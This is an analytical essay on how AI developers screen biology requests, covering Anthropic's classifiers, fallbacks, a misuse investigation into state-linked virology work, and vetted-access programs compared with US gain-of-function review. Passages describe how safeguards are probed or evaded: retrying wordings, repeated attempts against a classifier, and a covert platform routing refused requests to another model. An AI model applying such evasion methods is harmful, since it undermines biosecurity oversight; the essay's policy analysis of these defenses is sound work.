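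Staff then developed training data from the rules. Anthropic has not described this step in detail, but suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the constitution allows questions about how vaccines work and blocks requests to redesign a virus. Developers can produce thousands of sample requests of both kinds, in many different wordings, and label each one as allowed or blocked. The classifier learns from these labels. When a real request arrives, the classifier estimates how closely the request resembles the examples it learned to block, rather than looking up the rule.

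After retraining the classifier, Anthropic checked that it would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gave no detection rate. The company reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers and had not found one. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets around the safeguards on any request. The launch announcement has no comparable figure for biology.

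Anthropic also has to choose how cautious the classifier should be. A diagram in its August post arranges requests from clearly benign on the left, through dual-use, to clearly harmful on the right. Anthropic wants to block both dual-use and harmful requests. Because the classifier makes mistakes, Anthropic places the boundary to the left of where dual-use content begins, creating a safety margin in which it also blocks some requests that are very likely benign. A wider margin catches more disguised requests but also blocks more harmless ones. In June the margin covered most of ordinary biology, and in August Anthropic narrowed it.

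The diagram also affects what counts as a mistake. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on content outside the classifier's scope. Professional virology is inside that scope, so a vaccine researcher could be blocked every day without raising the company's false-positive rate. Many of those blocks would be errors under the more usual definition, which counts any blocked request that should have been allowed.

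Blocked requests normally go to a fallback model. Since the summer, Opus 5 has replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology requests. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to dangerous discoveries, so it has only the narrower biology safeguards of Opus 4.8. Developers who build software with Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (API) have to set up fallback themselves. Otherwise, a blocked request ends with a refusal and a category such as biology.

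A fallback is far better than a refusal for a student with a question about cell division, because Opus 5 will probably answer well. But an adversary can get an answer from it too. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 did not have the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it received. That may be true of long projects, but the gap on individual questions is smaller. In one virology test that includes images, human experts averaged 22%, Opus 4.8 scored 47% and Mythos 5 scored 56%. The fallback protects people only to the extent that Anthropic is right about which tasks the weaker model cannot do.

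### The August update and what followed

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that in its own testing, the new classifier had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company said people asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology would notice the biggest difference, and clinicians would get more help. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5 because these subjects are dual-use.

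Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it described the figure as a reduction in biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, *Made with Fable 5.1* described it as a reduction for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks a day, 800 on elementary questions and 200 on professional research. Cutting the 800 by 85% leaves 120, and adding the 200 research fallbacks gives 320, a 68% reduction overall. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all the original fallbacks were on elementary questions.

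Most of the people whom the classifier stopped in June may have been making requests that Anthropic soon decided were safe. If so, the figure would mostly measure how broad the first version was. The announcement gave no matching figure for harmful requests that the new version misses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gain in convenience reduced protection.

Fable 5.1 came out in September with the same biology safeguards, although Anthropic's tests found the underlying model more capable than its predecessor. Fable 5.2, the current version, followed on November 9. In early testing it produced about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If both reductions applied to the same mix of requests, blocks would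 now be 0.15 × 0.60, or 9%, of their level at launch. This estimate is rough because the two tests may have covered different users and products.

Most biology research tasks still go to Opus 5. Organizations doing beneficial biomedical research can instead apply for access to Mythos through a verification program, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as recently expanded.

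Similar classifiers now screen requests to Opus 5.5, a newer model than Opus 5, and dual-use biology requests are again sent to Opus 5. If Anthropic keeps Opus 5 in this role while its other models improve, researchers without special access will fall further behind with each release. If Anthropic moves them to a stronger model, it will have to decide again how much biological help is safe to give to strangers.

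### Where the deliberation went

Under the US policy, at least five people with relevant expertise consider each project. With Fable 5, experts commented on the rules for everyone's requests before any arrived, and nobody deliberates on individual requests.

Using a classifier to make these decisions has some advantages. Experts can spend weeks on a difficult distinction because their answer will apply to a huge number of requests. The classifier applies the same rules to a famous university and an unknown one, whereas two committees might disagree about the same experiment. Anthropic can also correct a bad rule for all its users at once, as it did two months after the launch, but a university that learns from a bad decision does not automatically improve decisions elsewhere.

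The drawback is that rule-writers have to imagine cases in advance. A committee reviewing a proposal to study snake venom could ask which compounds the team wanted, how much it would make and who would have access to the freezer, and might approve the work in an afternoon. The classifier can only act on what the request contains, and it generally blocks toxicology.

Mistakes can also arise because the constitution contains a bad rule or because the classifier learned a good rule badly from its examples. A blocked researcher cannot tell which happened. Better training data would fix the second problem, but someone would have to change the rule to fix the first.

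Outside experts cannot easily help, because the constitution is not public. Anthropic has published the diagram and examples of subjects on each side of the line. It describes the people who commented only as "a diverse range of experts", without giving their names, number or fields. It does not report what they disagreed about or whether it rejected any of their advice. The System Card names organizations that helped test the model's abilities, including Deloitte and Dyno Therapeutics, but this work is separate from advising on what the model should answer.

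A developer could publish its procedures, as research institutions had to under the 2024 policy, without revealing exactly which requests its classifier allows. It has a reasonable case for keeping the detailed rules secret, since an adversary could use them to write requests that just pass. That reason does not apply to who the experts were, how the company handles conflicts of interest or why it considers drug design too risky for general access.

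### What a blocked user learns

In Anthropic's own apps, users see a notice that the model has switched, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation then stays with Opus unless they switch back. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says users can edit the message and try again, or turn off automatic switching so a block pauses the conversation. They can also report a mistaken block with the "Send feedback" button.

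Anthropic says the reports sent through this button help it narrow the safeguards, so a complaint may improve a later version of the classifier. The button is not an appeal, however, as the help page mentions no person who will reconsider the request and no deadline for a reply. The 2024 policy did give PIs a way to appeal.

Users may also struggle to tell what caused the block, because the classifier checks everything the model reads, including attached files, web search results and saved memory. Someone who uploads a long review article for help with grammar could be blocked because of a passage on toxins that they had not thought about. The notice identifies the model that answered, but Anthropic does not say that it identifies the passage responsible.

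Telling users about a fallback is important, and Anthropic did not do so for every subject at launch. It had planned to limit Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models without notifying the user. The company apologized and made those interventions visible after what Simon Willison, a software developer who followed the episode on his blog, called "a huge outcry". Fallbacks in biology were already visible.

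Where Anthropic charges by use, it also bills for biology requests that the classifier blocks before any answer appears. It then bills separately for the answer from Opus, minus a credit for part of the extra processing. Anthropic says this is to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. Charging makes sense against someone who sends thousands of variations to find a gap, but it is harder to justify for a virologist, whose blocked requests do not count as false positives.

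The advice to edit and retry creates a similar difficulty, because it helps both a student whose clumsy wording triggered the classifier and an adversary trying to learn which wordings pass. In response, Anthropic looks for patterns across many requests. At launch, it required all Fable 5 traffic to be kept for 30 days for this purpose. It has since begun testing a system in which business customers store the data themselves, automated checks run on it there, and the customer does any human review by default. A research institute using this system would review its own scientists' flagged requests, much as an IRE reviews their projects, but only after the model had responded.

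### Could people review the blocks instead?

An example with invented numbers shows what human review would involve. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 biology requests a day, and 10 of them come from people who intend harm. The classifier detects 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
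| Harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,990 | 999,990 |

On an average day, the classifier makes about 10 correct blocks and 5,000 wrong ones. It is right about 99% of harmful requests and 99.5% of harmless ones, but harmful requests are so rare that only about one block in 500 stops someone dangerous. To make half of all blocks correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.001%, or one harmless request in 100,000.

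Spending ten minutes on each of the 5,000 wrong blocks would take about 833 hours a day, or more than 100 full-time reviewers who understand biology. Reviewing all million requests at the same rate would take more than 20,000 people. These reviewers would have no more information than the classifier. A service on this scale has to automate the first decision or leave it out.

A developer cannot work out from this how wide to make the safety margin. A stricter setting might detect 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly block 5% of harmless ones. The classifier would then miss one harmful request every 100 days instead of one every 10, and wrongly block 50,000 requests a day instead of 5,000. That is 500,000 additional wrong blocks for each additional harmful request stopped.

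Whether the stricter setting is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed request would do. If a wrong block costs a user five dollars' worth of time, stopping one more harmful request costs $2.5 million. If that request has a one in 100,000 chance of leading to an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $10 million and the stricter setting is worthwhile. If the chance is one in a million, the expected harm is $1 million and the setting costs more than it saves. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so experts who agree on every number about the classifier could still disagree about how strict it should be. Fallback to another model reduces both the cost of wrong blocks and the benefit of stopping harmful requests, because the harmless user still gets an answer and the harmful one loses only the difference between the two models.

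The averages also don't show which users are wrongly blocked. Suppose professional researchers make 20,000 of the million requests and receive 4,000 of the wrong blocks. One in five of their requests would then be wrongly blocked, compared with about 0.1% of everyone else's. These researchers are also among those most likely to use the model to develop a vaccine or treatment, so five dollars may be much too low an estimate of the value of their lost time. A developer that looked only at total blocks could report great progress without making the service any more useful to them.

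At a 99% detection rate, someone who sent 69 versions of the same request would have an even chance of getting at least one past the classifier if every attempt were independent. Real attempts are not independent, and a harmful project would probably need many successful answers rather than one. But the calculation shows why a developer needs to look at accounts as well as individual requests.

Scale is a much weaker argument against human appeals than against human review of every block. If 2% of the people behind the 5,000 wrong blocks asked for a second opinion, reviewers would have 100 cases a day, or about 17 hours of work, which two or three people could handle. Another person could check a random sample of 50 blocks in a little over eight hours, giving the company a regular estimate of how often the classifier blocks harmless work. Some adversaries would appeal too, so reviewers would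 need evidence about the applicant and the laboratory as well as the text of the request. For now, Anthropic leaves that to its verification program, which assesses organizations rather than individual requests.

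## A grant application blocked before any committee saw it

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for Claude's help with a grant application, and Anthropic's staff looked into who had sent it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes this case and four others in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

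The application was for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, sometimes for months, and has no licensed treatment. The research concerned how the virus spreads and evades the immune system, and it would have made the virus more harmful. Anthropic accepts that similar work could lead to better vaccines and drugs, but it also worried that a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak because chikungunya already circulates in nature.

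The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the request. Anthropic had not yet released Fable 5, so this was presumably one of the narrower classifiers the company uses on its other models. Stopping this request did not require a very broad block on biology.

Staff then read the material and found a second reason for concern. The application suggested that the research was civilian, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Although Claude had given no help, Anthropic decided that the content and the institution together justified a full investigation.

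### What staff found after the block

The investigation led to a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models in regions where Anthropic does not offer its service. Many were virologists, with links to civilian and military institutions. The platform's developers knew these customers disliked Claude's refusals, and arranged for another company's model to take the requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic did not name the model or say whether it answered these requests.

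None of this was visible in the application itself. Staff found it by looking at many accounts together. The block and the end of the investigation both fell in May, so the inquiry took less than a month, whereas the federal review body under the July 2026 policy has 90 days for its part of the process alone.

Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to close the networks that had carried the traffic, and shared its findings with government authorities and the other AI developers affected. The operator returned within days, and the platform's customers kept reaching Claude through other channels. The chikungunya research continued. Claude helped edit later documents from the project, which described the changes to the virus in less worrying terms. Anthropic infers from these documents that the researchers had gone beyond writing a proposal.

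Press accounts mostly left this out. According to an NBC News report quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic said it had blocked all attempts by the researchers. That is accurate for the grant application but not for the later editing.

### The other four cases

One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu, including how the virus adapts to mammals. This is close to the question behind the H5N1 experiments that NIH funded before 2012. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so all the exchanges took place on two of its weakest. The company describes the models' help as "primarily clerical", but its list of tasks includes designing studies, which most scientists would not call clerical. Its other argument, that neither model can do biology research at an expert level, is better. Anthropic thinks that the project was at a very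 early stage but that the research group probably had samples of the virus.

A second grant application, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, was not blocked. A reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and one of them had Claude Opus 5 write the whole application in about an hour. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The classifier did not intervene because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic points out that knowing how such a virus evades immunity is just as useful to someone who wants to make it stronger. When Fable 5's classifier blocks a biology request, Opus 5 answers instead, so the broad block on Fable 5 would probably not have kept this user from getting the application written.

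The remaining two cases involved venoms and toxins, and most of the work was computational. One researcher built a collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and antidepressants, but the same system could produce paralyzing compounds. The other researcher redesigned several toxins, also largely for stated medical purposes. Both projects had state support. The classifier let nearly everything through, as Anthropic intended, because it is meant to stop novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

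Most experts also worry about novices. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who thought AI's chief threat was that it lowers the barrier for less-skilled people and states. Anthropic's five cases instead involve working scientists, several of whom apparently had laboratories and government money, and in three cases the model did most of what they asked. Five examples that the company chose for being notable cannot show which group is more dangerous, but they do show that a classifier built for novices is of little use with experts.

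### What Anthropic could not determine

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them at risk. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said of the chikungunya application that "what we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). He added that gain-of-function research at a military institution was still concerning.

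Two outside experts read the report before its release, and both found the cases more alarming than Anthropic did. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs under President Obama, told Volz that the cases were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said they were real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build dangerous pathogens. Weber may be right about who these people were, but his description goes further than what Anthropic claims to have established.

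Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody could determine from the report what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons program. Studying the pathogens is not suspicious in itself, since they already cause disease in parts of the world. A military institute's involvement is not suspicious in itself either, since the US military also funds research on infections that threaten its troops. A second expert, who asked Gounder not to name them, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers bypassing regional blocks to get the same help as their American and European colleagues.

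Much of this disagreement is about how to interpret the evasion. Koblentz accepts that hiding one's identity can be a sign of a weapons program, but also that scientists may just want the best tools for their careers. Evasion is also almost no evidence of what a given user is doing, because anyone who uses Claude from a blocked region has to get around the block, whether they are designing a weapon or correcting a student's thesis.

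Military affiliation is somewhat more informative. To use invented numbers, if one in 100 virology projects in a country belongs to a weapons program, and military institutes are involved in weapons projects five times as often as in other projects, then a military host raises the probability that a project belongs to a weapons program from 1% to about 5%. There would still be about 20 legitimate military-hosted projects for every dangerous one. A cautious company might well refuse to help with all of them, but it could not claim to have identified a weapons project.

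No one outside Anthropic has the real numbers. The company reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. McPhillips described all of them as potentially concerning, but Anthropic said that most were ordinary civilian science and only some had notable dual-use potential, without saying how many.

The scientists may not know the answer either. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet organization that developed biological weapons while most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. An honest reply from such a researcher would have misled both an AI company and a review committee.

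### The same application under US rules

A US scientist who had the same idea in May 2026 could not have taken it to a working federal review, because NIH's 2025 suspension was still in force and the replacement policy was two months away.

The July policy might well have stopped the application too, as the classifier did. The research apparently sought two of the seven listed outcomes, greater transmissibility and the disruption of useful immunity, so only the second test, on serious consequences for society, would have remained. Reviewers could have argued about that test, because chikungunya is painful and disabling but less frightening than bird flu. If they decided that a more transmissible version could fill hospitals, the project would have been DGOF research and ineligible for federal money.

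But they would have given it at different times. Someone who asks a model for help with a first draft will usually not have an attestation or an initial risk-benefit analysis yet, because the PI does not need them until the proposal goes to the agency.

One could argue from this that a model should help with drafts and leave the judgement to reviewers. Scientists use applications to tell a funding agency what they want to do, and a clear application is easier to review. Refusing to help does not keep the proposal from a committee, since the scientist can write it alone.

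This works for help with grammar, but much less well for help with the science. If a model suggests a better experiment, the PI keeps the suggestion whatever the committee later decides. In the orthopoxvirus application, Claude provided most of the thinking that reviewers would normally assess. Such help also makes the reviewers' job harder, because they have traditionally taken a good proposal as some evidence that the scientist understands the work and its dangers. An application that a model wrote in an hour is much weaker evidence of that.

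A developer that wanted to respect the later review could let its model edit grant applications but not help design experiments. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a scientist who pastes in a rough draft and asks for improvements is often asking for both.

### What a committee would have learned

Koblentz told Gounder that before linking research to a weapons program, he would want to know the scientist's publications and interests, the institution's affiliations, the source of the money, and any other evidence that the country has such a program. An IRE would have most of the information about the scientist, institution, and funding on the first day, and intelligence agencies could tell the federal review body about other evidence of a weapons program.

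A committee could also have asked about the laboratory. Anthropic knew that the chikungunya work was to take place at a military institute, but it does not report knowing what containment the institute had, who could enter, how the staff had trained or whether they had done such work safely before. A committee could have visited the laboratory, asked whether a weakened strain would answer the same question, and told the PI which aims to drop. The staff who investigated had a different job, which was to find out who was behind the accounts.

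On the other hand, Anthropic saw things that no committee would. An IRE receives finished documents from one PI about one project. Anthropic could see that dozens of scientists were using the same covert service, what its developers thought their customers wanted, and how the description of the chikungunya project changed from one document to the next. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the agents vague in quarterly progress reports. Anyone who read those reports would have noticed the vagueness without knowing it was deliberate.

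The reason may have been innocent, such as protecting a discovery before publication. But the case exposes a weakness in any review that relies on what the PI writes, as the US review does. An AI company sees some of that writing as the PI drafts it.

### People whom US review does not reach

A US committee would almost certainly never have seen the chikungunya application, although the comparison so far has assumed that one would. The researchers worked in a region where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic would not name the region, but NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, lists China, Iran and Russia among the excluded countries. The July policy works through US federal funding, and losing that funding is no threat to scientists whose own government pays for their work.

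The researchers' institutions may have had their own review process. Anthropic says that the bird flu researcher worked in a credible institutional context, but it doesn't say whether a committee had reviewed that project or any of the others. Claude's classifier may have been the only outside check on the chikungunya application, or one of several.

The best argument for putting safeguards in the AI service is that a classifier applies to whoever sends the request, wherever they are and whoever funds them. It covers the foreign military institute as well as the privately funded US laboratory, which the July policy does not bind. The US government has no comparable way to influence research abroad that it does not fund.

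The argument is limited because the safeguards control the use of only one company's model, and the research can continue without it. The chikungunya project advanced after the block and the ban. If Claude had been the only good model, losing it might have mattered a great deal, but the platform already had another. How much a refusal slows a project depends largely on what other developers allow.

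The bird flu case is better evidence that the safeguards have some effect. The researcher worked for weeks with models that were poor at biology, and Anthropic estimates that a stronger model would have given substantially more help. This is the company's judgement of its own product, but the researcher's behavior fits it, since someone with an equally convenient and more capable alternative would presumably have used that instead.

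The checks also depend on the company's willingness to make them. Gounder reports that Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the cases but called it bad news that its efforts were voluntary. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, made the same complaint more angrily and asked Congress to ban catastrophic uses of AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* that AI companies are in the uncomfortable position of making value judgements for a whole society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". His point applies especially abroad, because a virologist in an excluded country has no say over Washington or Anthropic, whereas scientists at a US university can at least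 lobby the government that writes their rules.

### A ban without a finding of guilt

Anthropic says it banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions, so it did not have to decide what the research was for. A rule about location is easy to apply and requires no knowledge of biology. US policy also relies on one when it refuses to fund research in countries of concern. But the bans are not evidence about the research itself, because a scientist developing a painkiller would have been treated the same as one developing a weapon.

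A legitimate scientist in an excluded region has only a limited complaint about this, because they were not entitled to use the service they lost. Their more serious problem is that they had no permitted way to get it, since neither a good safety record nor approval from their institution would have made them eligible. Bans on shared accounts also affect people whose work nobody has questioned. The reseller in the orthopoxvirus case had more than a dozen customers, and only one of them wrote that application.

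A scientist in the United States would be a harder case. Suppose a virologist at a US university studies a mosquito-borne virus with Pentagon funding. The research and its military connection could closely resemble the chikungunya case. Such connections may soon become more common. Gounder reports that up to $2 billion could move from NIH to the Pentagon under a new agreement on biodefense and pandemic preparedness. Anthropic could not ban this virologist because of their location, so it would have to act on suspicion or not at all.

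Closing an account stops all of a scientist's work with the model, including teaching materials and unrelated data analysis, whereas a scientist whose project fails federal review can go on with other work. Anthropic does not describe asking the researchers to explain themselves in any of the five cases. There may have been little point in asking people who used disposable accounts under false names, but asking an identifiable professor would take one email, and the company could limit the account's access to sensitive biology while it waited for the reply. That would be a reasonable minimum before a permanent ban, given how little Anthropic could establish about intent in its most notable cases.

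### What sharing the findings adds

Anthropic shared its findings on chikungunya with other AI developers and with government authorities. The platform was sending refused requests to a competitor's model, so a ban by one company would mostly have moved the researchers to other companies' models. If several developers recognize the same network, it has fewer models it can use.

Governments can find much of the information Koblentz said was missing. An intelligence service may already know what a military institute does, who funds it and whether the country has a weapons program. A few flagged requests would mean little on their own, but they might fit with other evidence. Information could even end up back in US review. PIs must name their foreign collaborators, so a US project could later run into difficulty because an AI company had flagged one of them, and the PI might never learn why.

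Anthropic argues that AI companies will increasingly see threats that governments cannot, and that early warning leaves time for a policy response or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. This is plausible, and the toxin case supports it. But the same access lets a company pass a scientist's unpublished ideas to a foreign government because it finds them worrying. Honest researchers also have reasons to avoid this, including commercial secrecy and fear of their own authorities. If they switch to less capable models on their own computers, Anthropic will no longer be able to monitor them or any dangerous users who do the same.

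Anthropic has not said which authorities received the information, what it contained or what they did with it. Governments rarely discuss such matters and may not have told the company what they did. An IRE that approves a project checks on it at least once a year and can find out whether its concerns were justified. Anthropic used what it learned from the five cases in its safeguards without knowing whether any of the scientists had been doing something wrong.

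## Checking the researcher instead of the experiment: vetted access

Anthropic's staff learned who was behind the chikungunya application only after a classifier had blocked it. Under vetted access, a developer checks an organization's identity, purpose and controls in advance, then loosens the safeguards for people who work there. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programs like this for biologists.

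The developer uses this information to decide whom to trust with a wide range of questions, whereas an institutional review entity (IRE) would use it to judge one experiment.

### How OpenAI vets biologists

OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for "select institutions that have service agreements". Institutions ask their account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers each applicant's biosafety and security controls and what it intends to do with the models. OpenAI gives no launch date, but the program probably dates from about July 2025, because its page refers to the safety report for ChatGPT agent, which came out that month.

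Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas. The models still block content associated with weaponization or "other acute risks", and OpenAI still applies its usage policies and monitors for abuse. The page does not name the models or list the topics that approval covers, so a university could not use it to tell whether joining would help a particular laboratory.

A later program covers OpenAI's mainline models, the general-purpose ones that most customers use. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lets an organization without an existing contract accept the company's standard services agreement instead. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organization's behalf. They also need a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. OpenAI can ask for more documents before approval and at any time during the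 access period.

The terms restrict use to "legitimate, beneficial, and institutionally authorized" research described in the approved application. On the form, OpenAI asks applicants to confirm that they have ways to report misconduct, controls on insiders such as periodic reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorized access.

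The customer bears most of the responsibility for mistakes. False information in the application is a breach of contract, and so is failing to report changes to it. If someone uses the access in violation of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer generally has to cover OpenAI's costs. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund whenever it thinks this is necessary to protect its services or business.

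OpenAI's most capable biology models belong to a separate family, GPT-Rosalind. According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the company launched it as a research preview on April 16, 2026 and opened it to eligible organizations worldwide on September 11. Access has two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for frontier biology and is the only one with the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Organizations in the Discovery tier need a further review to move up.

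According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Discovery users get a less capable model and stricter monitoring than Research users. This makes sense if OpenAI checks Research applicants more thoroughly. But if it approves the wrong Research applicant, misuse would be worse because the model is stronger, and later monitoring would be less likely to catch the mistake.

Approval of an organization does not automatically give everyone in it access. Administrators choose which members can use the model, and those members are not allowed to share credentials or offer the model to outsiders through their own product. For a laboratory at a US university, the principal investigator or a designated lead can apply through a separate academic plan. OpenAI warns that one laboratory's approval does not extend to other people at the university just because they have a university email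 address.

Applicants can question a decision by following the instructions in their decision notice or contacting customer support. The help page does not promise that a different person will review the case, and it says that a new application does not guarantee approval.

Through its Rosalind Biodefense initiative, OpenAI also pays for trusted developers to use GPT-Rosalind in tools that could help prepare for a biological threat. Academics can apply, and the initiative selects people partly by what they plan to build, which makes it more like project review than the other programs are.

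### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic was already making exceptions by hand in May 2025, when it first put strict biology classifiers on a model. It said it exempted some users from the classifiers after examining whether their organization was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information, but it listed no criteria concerning laboratory safety.

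The Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP) is the formal successor to this arrangement. On August 27, 2026, Anthropic said that it was working with the US government on a way for life scientists to use Mythos-class models, and that it had enrolled the first participants. The program was still invite-only in early September, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. Researchers can now apply, although access still goes to what Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* calls "vetted organizations".

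Participants can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that Anthropic describes as "more permissive for biology-related work". These safeguards should allow at least some of the professional biology work that Fable redirects to a weaker model. The Mythos 5.2 page does not specify what applicants must show, what stays blocked, how they can challenge a refusal or when approval expires.

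The inclusion of Opus matters because it designs proteins nearly as well as Mythos. In a 24-hour test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, Anthropic reports a score of 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. The previous Mythos model scored 79.1%. A biologist doing this work may therefore gain more from the looser safeguards than from the choice between the two current models. The small gap also means that a developer cannot control protein design just by restricting its most capable model.

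The 30-day data retention introduced with Fable 5 also applies to Mythos models by default. Until customers can store the data themselves, some cybersecurity customers can keep an existing arrangement under which Anthropic stores nothing, but the company announced no such exception for life scientists. A drug company with an unpublished molecule would have to decide whether using the better model is worth the risk of exposing its secrets.

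The US government also has some say over who gets these models. Export controls interrupted access to an earlier model, Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for some US organizations after the government approved. The August announcement did not explain what role officials would have in choosing life scientists. If they help vet applicants, they could supply intelligence a company lacks, but a scientist they reject may find it even harder to learn why.

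Anthropic also has a commercial interest in drug development. The company has built a biology laboratory, has said it will run preclinical drug programs, and bought the startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. A spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery. Even so, Anthropic may have to decide whether a potential competitor can use its best biology model. There is no evidence that it has treated competitors unfairly. But an IRE member with a stake in a project must step aside, and a developer could similarly let an outside panel decide competitors' applications.

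### Approval for a project and approval for an account

OpenAI's phrase "institutionally authorized" could mean that an IRE or a biosafety committee has approved the work, or only that the head of a department knows about it. The biosafety controls that OpenAI considers are useful evidence about an institution's buildings and procedures, but they do not show that anyone has assessed the experiment a scientist is asking about.

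It would work badly for developers to require a letter of approval from an IRE, because most biology never needs one. The rule would exclude most people doing safe work, such as a scientist who studies how plants respond to drought. It would also admit a few people doing the most sensitive work, since a researcher with a borderline experiment on a dangerous virus might well have a letter.

The negative attestation that PIs sign when they apply for federal money would be more useful. A developer could ask for a copy and the project's title, and would then have a statement from a named person who could lose funding for lying. Scientists with early ideas, private money or foreign employers would still need another route.

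What each kind of approval covers also differs:

| Type of approval | Who applies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US policy of July 2026 | The PI, through the institution | One project, with any conditions reviewers set |
| OpenAI's trusted access for mainline models | Someone with authority to act for the organization | Research activities described in the application |
| GPT-Rosalind | The organization, or a PI at a US university | Internal work by approved users |
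| Anthropic's LSVP | Life scientists at organizations that Anthropic vets | Use of named model classes with looser biology safeguards |

Suppose a university laboratory gets access to a model to help develop a dengue vaccine. One morning, a postdoctoral researcher asks the model to compare results from two vaccine trials. In the afternoon, she asks for help designing an experiment on how the virus might escape the immunity the vaccine produces. An IRE's approval of the vaccine work would not cover the second experiment, which could fall under one of the policy's seven outcomes. The PI would have to assess it, and tell the funding agency if the project's aims had changed.

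Both requests would come from the same account. OpenAI's terms require customers to report material changes to their application, so the laboratory might have to send an update. But the permitted activities include vaccine development, computational biology and "laboratory research support". A truthful application could describe most of what a biology department does, and the researcher could reasonably believe it covers both experiments.

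The reporting duties also have different triggers. PIs must report within 24 hours when a project may have become DGOF research, even by accident. OpenAI's customers have the same 24 hours, but they only have to report misuse, unauthorized access or violations of the terms. An honest scientist can get a dangerous result without any of these occurring. The developer might therefore never hear about the event that most concerns an IRE, and its model could go on helping with the next step.

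A developer could reduce this difference by approving projects within an organization's account. Researchers would choose a project at the start of a conversation, and the classifier would compare their requests with the project's approved description, which users could not rewrite to get a different answer. Scientists would find it annoying to register every new idea, so a developer would probably want to limit this to the most sensitive topics.

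### A rule that joins topics and credentials

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, a workshop paper by Evžen Wybitul of ETH Zurich, proposes a more precise way to decide access based on both what someone asks and who they are. A developer would work with experts to sort sensitive information into categories by subject and risk, then choose a credential for each category. In the paper's example from pathogen biology, basic knowledge is open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and information about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certification.

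The system would check each answer as the model writes it. One can express the rule in symbols. If *c* is the category of an answer, *R(c)* is the set of credentials that the category requires and *V(u)* is the set of credentials that the system has verified for user *u*, then the user gets the answer when

*R(c)* ⊆ *V(u)*,

which means that the user has every credential on the list. A standard classifier considers only *c*, so it treats all users alike. Vetted access as OpenAI and Anthropic now practise it depends mostly on *V(u)*, since one approval loosens the safeguards for many subjects at once. The proposal would use both for every answer.

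The paper's sample question is "What features of viral surface proteins are recognized by human antibodies?" Suppose a vaccine researcher asks it. The model begins to answer, and the system classifies the answer as high-risk and checks her record for a biosafety certification. It finds one, so she gets the full answer and does not have to explain herself again when she asks a follow-up question.

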